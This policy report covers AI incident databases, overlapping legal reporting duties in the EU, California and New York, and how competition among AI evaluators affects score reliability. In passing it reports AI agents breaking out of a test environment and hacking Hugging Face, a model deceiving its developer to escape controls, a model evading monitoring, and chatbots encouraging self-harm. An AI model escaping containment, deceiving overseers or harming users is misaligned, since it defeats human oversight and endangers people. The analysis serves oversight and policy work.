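Counting incidents one by one makes little sense for very common harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. The estimate extrapolates from OpenAI's figures to the whole industry and could be far off. But if it is even roughly right, AIID's 12 records are useful only as illustrations, not as a count. Surveys and the companies' own data are better suited to measuring harms this common.

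### Gaps that the databases share

Incident databases mostly share the same gaps, which limits how much combining them helps. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024 concerned the United States, while 2.3% concerned India, which has about four times as many people. The news sites that supplied the most AIID reports were all British or American, led by *The Guardian*. Seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of AIID's incidents. Adding one volunteer who reads Hindi might improve AIID's coverage of India more than adding another English-language database would.

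The databases also cover sectors unevenly. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts made up 21% of AIAAIC's incidents, compared with 4% for banking and financial services. Ledford noticed that AIM's worker incidents also tended to concentrate in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. These differences probably reflect press attention more than harm, since it's hard to believe that AI hurts actors and writers so much more than, say, warehouse workers or loan applicants.

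The databases' completeness also depends on the type of harm. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three databases, and a third of them concerned sexualized images or sexual exploitation. They warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most, because a harm such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event to report. AIM supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47. These numbers don't measure each database's coverage, because an incident that appeared in several databases was counted under only one.

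Completeness can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases in AIID. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage. The proposal treats this underreporting as the much larger effect. If so, a flat count could hide a rising number of incidents, and adding more databases based on news reports wouldn't reveal the increase.

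### When another database adds coverage

In the example with 10,000 incidents, the first news-based database covers 10% of them and the second brings the total to 23%, so the second is well worth having. A third, also with 2,000 incidents from the same press, would add only about 444 new ones, and a fourth of that size about 148. No number of news-based databases can cover more than the 3,000 incidents that reached the press. A database of only 1,000 incidents that never reached the press would add all 1,000.

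A project that doesn't collect incidents itself adds no coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new risk and severity labels to AIID's records. These labels can be very helpful for analysis, but every incident in the tracker is already in AIID.

Social media is one possible new source of incident reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts in which people described AI systems working against their users' wishes, for example by deleting data. After scoring the posts, the researchers had 895 reports to sort into separate incidents. They grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that involved the same product and the same action within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the final count could be too high or too low.

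Many of these episodes would be too minor for a newspaper, so a database of them would probably add a lot that AIM lacks. It would add less to AIID, which already accepts social media posts. It would also have its own biases, since people who post about a misbehaving coding assistant aren't typical of everyone AI might harm.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to AIM directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions could help most with harms that no journalist covered, if victims know about the option. Court rulings will overlap more with the news, though courts can hear disputes, such as one over a benefits algorithm, that no reporter notices. Confidential reports to governments could reveal even more incidents that the news misses.

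Even a rich new source wouldn't necessarily reveal how many incidents are still missing. As *The Agent Incident Registry* points out, NASA says the reports in its confidential system for pilots can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody knows how many people choose not to report.

It is much easier to find out whether a proposed database would add anything. Its maintainers could search AIID, AIM and AIAAIC for their first 200 records. If 180 are already there, they are mostly duplicating work. If only 20 are, they have probably found a new source of reports, but they should check that the other 180 are separate incidents and not ones already listed under different headlines.

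## Legal duties to report AI incidents to different authorities

Governments can order developers to hand over records that journalists can't get. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws requiring developers to report some incidents. Reports under each law go to different authorities, which keep most of what they receive secret. A developer that operates in all three places may have to report the same event several times, and each authority ends up with a database that the others can't search.

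### Who reports what to whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. According to the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

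The state's reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a cause, a severity rating or an identifier. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports. The office also runs a separate confidential channel for large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

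The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, and even the versions shared with the legislature and governor may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The office must instead produce an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The first is due January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

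The table compares SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and two articles of the EU's AI Act.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market regulator of the country where the incident happened | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No routine publication |
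| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 (applies since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized annual summary from January 2027 |
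| New York RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | Annual report by the office |

The EU's Article 73 covers AI systems in uses that the law lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, while Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has been postponing the high-risk rules it depends on, to December 2027 for most systems. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for Article 55's "without undue delay", depending on the harm.

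Article 73 could create as many as 27 national collections of incident reports, one per member state, though national authorities must pass reports of serious incidents on to the European Commission. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights when another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, as for medical devices.

More states may designate their own authorities to receive incident reports. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes a 2026 Illinois law that was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

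### An incident that counted in only one place

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

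California's threshold is very high. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. The second authority was useful because the EU had a different definition; under California's, neither government would have been owed a report.

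The EU's report may not help other developers much, though. GovAI, a think tank, objects that EU law doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. It recommends requiring both, and wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a similar proposal from OpenAI, which would require monitoring models in training or evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes recommendations California published in November to expand incident reporting, though these are not yet law. If the state adopts a lower threshold, it will miss fewer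 incidents, but more of the incidents reported to it will also be on file with the EU.

### Federal guidance, a task force and bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general duty for AI developers to report incidents. The main federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It lists ten voluntary practices. It also defines control incidents, and defines a near miss as an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

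An agent's action doesn't count as a control incident in Washington if an attacker directed it, for example through prompt injection. The EU defines a serious incident by the harm instead, so a death resulting from such an attack could still count as one.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should first meet its legal obligations, including any cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share details with two centers, one at NIST and one at the NSA. It is unclear how the centers would combine what they receive, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as future work.

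President Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that it has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. The White House declared disclosure mandatory on October 9, but eight days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still discussing mandatory reporting as under consideration. The declaration was therefore probably a political demand rather than an enforceable rule.

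Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. At a November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give AI developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models to cover, and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. Moran introduced the bill on June 25. Web searches turned up no later action on it, and none on H.R. 9333, a separate House bill.

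The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has drawn more attention. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the words of co-author Lori Trahan's office.

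Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft would have required developers to report incidents to both federal and state regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The draft would have standardized the definition of an incident and the deadlines, but several authorities would still have received reports, so it wouldn't necessarily have left a single database.

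The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only less stringent state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan's version seems the likelier starting point. Because that version would leave stricter state laws in place, developers could still face several definitions.

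California's law already has a way to reduce duplication without preemption. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead of reporting separately to California, even if the state then receives no report. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also be violating California law, so the state could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force by designating it.

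### Counting the reports after one accident

Suppose a California developer sells its most capable model in New York and the EU. It also sells an agent built on that model, which controls pressure in a heating network in Antwerp. One night the agent overrides a limit the network's operator set, a pipe bursts and a worker dies. The operator repairs the pipe within hours, but the same agent runs in other cities, so more people could be in danger. Assume everyone agrees this was a loss of control.

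If the accident happened in December 2026, the developer would have to make three reports. Under California's law, it would have 24 hours to warn an authority with jurisdiction, presumably the Belgian police or emergency services. Under the EU's code of practice, it would have ten days to report the death to the AI Office. It would also have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

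From January 2027, the developer would also have to send New York a fourth report, within 72 hours. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a fifth would go to the Belgian market regulator within ten days, because an agent that keeps a heating network safe is a high-risk system. The five mandatory reports would have four deadlines and use two legal definitions, if New York's definition continues to match California's. A developer that also followed the federal practices would report to NIST and the NSA under a third definition, for a total of seven reports. The count excludes workplace safety reports and any cybersecurity reports, for which the EU plans a single entry point.

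The number of required reports depends heavily on what happened to the worker. If the pipe had burst in an empty street and seriously damaged some buildings but hurt nobody, neither state would require a report, leaving only the two EU reports.

These deadlines also run from when the developer learns of an incident or has grounds to believe it happened, not from when it occurred. A developer that checks its logs every few months could therefore meet every deadline and still report very late. As Hoefer notes, Anthropic took from July to late September to detect the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the police criticized the delay.

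### Proposals for a common system

The oldest of the three main proposals would standardize the rules but leave several organizations to collect reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from the Georgetown research center CSET, recommends combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

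In Dixon and Frase's "federated" framework, one authority would set minimum requirements for other organizations to adapt. Separate databases would not necessarily exchange records. Their evidence comes partly from American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. That is a good reason to standardize fields and definitions, and the comparison with AI seems fair because AIID and AIAAIC share so few fields.

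In the Antwerp example, a common American standard could reduce the number of definitions from three to two, the American one and the EU's. It wouldn't reduce the number of reports unless one authority accepted a report made to another.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants a national database. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the nonprofit's director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, suggests mandatory reporting of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Companies could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily.

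Jeanmarie argues that companies could learn from one another's incidents and find root causes by comparing several. A national database would have this advantage over confidential state files only if companies could read it. If its staff kept reports as confidential as California does, they could spot patterns themselves but would need a way to warn developers without revealing who had reported the incidents.

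Neither proposal settles whether the organization that collects reports should also punish companies. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They compare systems on seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security
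- whether reports cover hazards, near misses or actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system meant for learning needs candid reports, so it might promise confidentiality and avoid fines, while one meant to hold companies accountable needs names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare because fear of a fine discourages people from reporting voluntarily. They conclude that pursuing both could require separate systems.

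This is a better argument for multiple databases than variety in general, because it rests on something that one body would find hard to do. But having several authorities doesn't guarantee that reporting is separate from enforcement. Although California's emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general handles enforcement, SB 53 lets either of them pass incident reports to other parts of government. A developer therefore has little reason to treat the emergency office as a safe place to admit mistakes.

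Wei and Heim also describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the agency's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

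Those figures support having several reporting channels, but the reports all ended up in one database, so the figures don't show that separate databases would work as well. Collisions are also easier to notice than many AI incidents. A bird strike can leave a damaged plane and witnesses at the airport, whereas a model that evades its developer's monitoring may leave evidence only in the company's logs. Extra channels would help most when an agent affects somebody outside the company, as happened at Hugging Face.

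### Cost and litigation

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what duplicate reporting costs AI developers. Much of the work is investigating the incident, which a developer has to do only once. Suppose an investigation takes 600 staff hours and each report takes 30 hours to write. Investigating and filing five reports would take 750 hours, compared with 630 for one report, an increase of 19%.

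Now suppose each authority asks its own follow-up questions, which take another 100 hours per authority to answer. The totals become 1,250 and 730 hours, so the first is 71% higher than the second. These numbers are invented, but they suggest agreeing on one set of questions could save more than agreeing on one form.

Even the larger difference, 520 hours, is about a quarter of one employee's working year. That is trivial for a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's incident duty also applies to smaller companies that train frontier models, and the extra hours would matter more to them. The deadlines could be a bigger problem than the total hours, because the 24-hour and 72-hour reports come due while engineers are still trying to stop the agent.

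Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects in the Bloomberg Government article that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and could produce information that isn't very useful. He would rather focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. This is a reasonable objection to making companies report every chatbot error, but it applies less to The Future Society's proposal, which would require reports only of high-consequence events. The Hugging Face case also shows that a narrow definition can exclude the events that governments want to know about.

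Thierer also warns that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Hoefer explains that a candid report may show what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is as valuable to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Filing multiple reports increases the risk because they may conflict. A developer might tell New York on the third day that an attacker caused the accident, then tell California on the fifteenth that the agent acted on its own. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report, but a lawyer could still present an honest correction as a change of story. The law's reporting section exempts the reports from public records requests but doesn't ban their use in court.

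Jeanmarie replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents and making improvements helps them do so. This is probably true for a company that fixed the problem. If a company instead reported a fault, didn't fix it and then had a second accident, the first report would be very damaging. That may be good for safety overall, but it also gives companies a reason to describe the first fault as vaguely as they can.

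Good official statistics may also benefit careful companies. McGregor of AIID told Bloomberg Government that without them, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. McGregor's example is aviation, where governments know how safe flying is per mile. AI has no obvious equivalent of a mile, so its statistics would also need some measure of use, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out.

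### Whether separate authorities check one another

A single authority can ignore a report or come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the NIST center, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center and the task force both answer to the White House, reporting an incident to both offers little protection against an administration that wants to keep it quiet. California or the EU would be a better check because neither takes orders from the president.

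An independent authority also needs the power to act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody breaks the law. The office could know about a dangerous pattern and be able to do little except tell others.

States can also test different rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Ziosi, 2026), argues that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, will soon be in force alongside California's 15-day one. If the faster reports turn out to be mostly guesswork, other governments can choose a longer deadline. A national law that overrode both states' rules now would prevent that comparison.

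Authorities can't tell that a developer has reported an incident to only one of them if they never compare reports. SB 53 allows California to send incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list doesn't mention foreign regulators, and it probably doesn't include agencies in other states. If a developer told EU regulators about an incident and left it out of its reports to California, officials in both places could follow their own rules without noticing.

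Unless the published summaries give enough detail to match incidents across the two states, nobody outside the two offices will be able to tell how many separate incidents were reported. For example, if California reported four anonymized incidents for 2027 and New York reported three, the true total could be anywhere from four to seven.

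## How competition affects the quality of records and scores

Several databases or registries may produce better or worse records than a single one would, depending on whom they compete for. A record is good if it is accurate, has enough detail to explain the outcome, and lets readers compare it with other records without being misled. Two accurate scores, for example, aren't comparable if one model had five attempts at each question and the other had one.

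Competition can improve one aspect of quality and damage another. For example, two rival registries might each add detail to attract researchers but test models under different settings, making their scores harder to compare.

### Competing for readers and competing for clients

People who rely on a record usually want it to be accurate. A hospital choosing between two models gains nothing from a flattering score, but the company that built one of them does. Competition should therefore favor careful testers when they compete for readers, and lenient ones when they compete for the business of the companies they assess.

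Many testers would face both pressures. A tester paid by developers needs their business, but its reports are worth paying for only while readers trust them.

Competition for readers also improves quality only if readers can recognize it. Readers who can't check a database's accuracy may choose one for its size or speed instead, and a database that lists the same lawsuit three times looks bigger than one that merges the entries. The OECD warns that its monitor can contain such duplicates, but an organization whose funding depended on having the most records would have less reason to remove them.

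The companies named in incident databases aren't really clients, so a company can't stop the AI Incident Database (AIID) from covering a failure by switching to a competitor such as AIAAIC. Corporate sponsors could have some influence, but a database that mistreated them would lose money and still have access to the news.

Developers have more control over tests and official reports, so they can engage in registry shopping, which means choosing to be tested by or report to whichever body will treat them most favorably. California lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, but this leaves little room for registry shopping because the federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as the state's.

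### The value of publishing only the best result

Suppose a model's true score is 60, and its developer sends it to two equally good testers. Their results are unbiased, but the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the results fall between 50 and 70. The developer sees both results and publishes the higher one.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is 60 in the long run. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the gap averages 2*σ*/√π, where *σ* is the standard deviation, so half the gap averages *σ*/√π. With *σ* = 10, half the gap averages about 5.6 points, so the developer publishes a score of about 65.6 on average. With five testers, the highest score is on average 1.163*σ*, or 11.6 points, too high.

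| Number of testers | Average overstatement if only the best result appears | Typical error of the average if every result appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 3.2 |

A developer could use this to overtake a better rival. If the rival's model has a true score of 65 and only one tester scores it, its expected score is 65. The weaker model's highest score from five tests is expected to be 71.6, even though every tester is honest and the published score is a real result.

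On a test of a dangerous skill, such as hacking, the lowest score looks best. A developer that published only the lowest of five scores would understate the danger by 11.6 points on average.

These gains would often be smaller in practice. AI testers tend to use the same sets of questions, so their errors are probably correlated. If any two testers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gains, to 2.8 points for two testers and 5.8 for five. A standard deviation of 10 points is also large. With independent errors and a standard deviation of two points, the gains would be only 1.1 and 2.3 points, though that could still change the order of two closely matched models.

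Publishing all five results removes the gain from publishing only the best one. The average of the five scores is 60 in the long run, because the errors average out to zero. Its typical error is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, compared with 10 points for a single test. Readers could also correct for the selection if they knew that the published score was the best of five, but the developer has no reason to tell them.

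A single registry wouldn't prevent selective publication by itself. A developer can test several private versions of a model on one leaderboard and release only the best, as some have done on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The registry would have to publish every attempt, and developers would have to register each one before seeing its score. Otherwise, they could describe the bad results as trial runs.

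Publishing every result also doesn't help when one tester is known to be lenient. If one of five testers scores every model 10 points too high, a developer can use only that tester and publish the single result it receives. The other four would lose business, and some might become more lenient to win it back. Research on other industries is mostly about this pressure on testers.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

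Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Borrowers pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study ratings by the two older agencies from 1995 to 2006. These ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When its share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale, such as from A− to A. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about one in nine.

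Higher ratings could mean that borrowers had become safer, so Becker and Milbourn also checked whether the ratings still predicted defaults. They found that ratings were less predictive where Fitch's share was high. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely as "investment grade" companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Bond prices support the same conclusion, because the relationship between ratings and the interest that investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch was strong.

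The study was observational, so Fitch might have expanded in industries where ratings were already getting less reliable. But Becker and Milbourn found no clear link between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits. Company accounts also predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch's share was high, which suggests that those industries weren't harder to judge.

Shopping for ratings probably doesn't explain the decline in their quality, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the American public, even if the borrower refuses to pay for a rating. A borrower therefore couldn't keep a bad rating by either agency from being published. Similarly, publishing every evaluation result stops companies from choosing among scores but doesn't stop testers from becoming more generous.

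Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition gave the agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Suppose a trusted tester's future business is worth $10 million, and one lenient report would keep a client worth $300,000 but carry a 10% chance of ruining the tester's reputation. Leniency has an expected cost of $1 million, so the tester stays strict. If five testers split the same market equally, each has only $2 million to lose. The expected cost of leniency falls to $200,000, which is less than the client is worth, so the tester has a financial reason to be lenient.

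These figures are invented, and a lack of competition can also lower quality. A tester with no rivals doesn't have to fear losing the client, which removes the $300,000 temptation, but its readers can't go elsewhere either, so it may lose very little business by being careless. In some economic models, competition improves quality because it makes losing a reputation a real threat.

Some evidence supports those models. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips on agencies that rate insurance companies. When S&P entered that market, where A.M. Best had been the only agency, ratings became more informative. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition also had good effects among equity analysts, who advise on companies' shares.

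Equity analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and their short-term predictions soon turn out right or wrong. A bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating, so an agency's leniency can go undetected for years. The insurance result is harder to explain this way, but it concerns the entry of a second agency, while Fitch was the third. A first rival might do more good than later ones, which would fit Becker and Milbourn's view that reputation works best with modest competition.

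*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that agencies' strategies for rating governments vary across the economic cycle, so a finding from 1995 to 2006 might not hold in other periods.

### Car inspections in New York

Leniency is easier to see in car emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages to test cars at a fixed price, so they can't compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that had failed them, and a regular customer's repairs can bring in far more than the test fee.

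Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that organizations such as police departments and power companies run to test only their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and having other stations nearby didn't raise their pass rates.

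Mechanics can sometimes pass a faulty car by erasing the codes stored in its computer, and the state's rules made this easier for models from 1996 to 2000 than for later ones. An additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point, but had almost no effect on the newer cars. Competition therefore seems to have done little harm where the test was hard to manipulate.

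Newly opened stations responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones. A new station has few regular customers and needs to find some quickly. The same could be true of a new AI tester, although it might instead try to stand out by building a reputation for strictness.

Supervision didn't eliminate the problem, even though state officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 alone, at least one per station, and revoked 66 licenses.

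### Assigning auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They randomly selected about half for a new system in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and left the rest to do both as before.

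Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper work. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

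The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully when they were assigned to a factory. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it the most.

The reforms were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment without a decent fee might have produced honest auditors who couldn't afford to take measurements. If auditors had been rechecked but not randomly assigned, they would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency.

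The experiment didn't vary the number of auditors either, so it doesn't show that many are better than one. But dozens of audit firms took part, which shows that reporting can be much more honest even with many testers. It also suggests that how testers are chosen, paid and checked may matter more than how many there are.

### Which of these features AI evaluation shares

AI testing is most like the factory audits in Gujarat when a developer chooses and pays its own tester and can keep the report private. Illinois now requires some developers to use outside safety auditors. If those developers can freely choose their auditors and replace any who are too strict, they will have much the same power over them as the Gujarat factories had over theirs.

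A leaderboard that tests publicly available models is in a stronger position because, like Moody's, it can publish a score whether or not the company wants one. But testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, usually requires the developer's help. Similarly, credit rating agencies can rate ordinary corporate bonds from public accounts, but Becker and Milbourn note that issuers of more complex products can avoid a rating by withholding information.

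Some testing mistakes come to light much sooner than others. If a model scores well on programming but writes bad code, users will notice within days. If a tester wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon, the mistake may stay hidden for years, or until a disaster. Competition therefore seems more likely to improve programming tests than tests for rare catastrophes, which are more like predicting defaults on long-term bonds.

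AI tests also vary in how easy they are to manipulate. A tester with a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader has little room to falsify a score, but if it can choose the settings, it can raise or lower the score without falsifying anything. For example, it can give a model five attempts at each question on a test where a high score looks good, or very little time on a hacking test where a low score looks good. A rule fixing those settings could have the same effect on AI tests as the stricter limits on newer cars had in New York.

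Parts of the Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy. A public body or industry fund could charge developers a fee, assign testers at random and pay other testers to repeat a fifth of the tests. Many organizations would still do the testing, but a single body would assign the work. Random assignment would be harder for specialized tests, such as those for biological weapons, if only two or three organizations had the expertise or security clearance.

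The comparison with credit ratings and inspections is weakest for incident databases that rely on the news, because the companies they cover don't hire them. The greater risk for these databases is that editors copy one another's mistakes or compete to have the most records, and there is little evidence about either in the research on credit ratings and inspections.

### Whether several evaluators correct one another

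Supporters of multiple registries could reply that other testers will expose lenient ones, but this requires at least two organizations to publish results for the same model on the same test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens by auditing 101,955 published results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 tests. Most of the data came from the shared repository Every Eval Ever.

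For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a test, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score that could have exposed a mistake. The repository doesn't contain every published score, and the audit sometimes failed to recognize that two names referred to the same test. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower for cross-checking to be normal.

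Independent testing also seems to be uneven. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tests of AI agents, compared with 0.8% on safety tests. The low figure for safety tests is encouraging, though a result from only one independent tester still has no other independent result to check it against.

When several organizations scored the same model on the same test with the same metric, their scores often differed. In 94 of 181 such groups of scores (51.9%), the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100.

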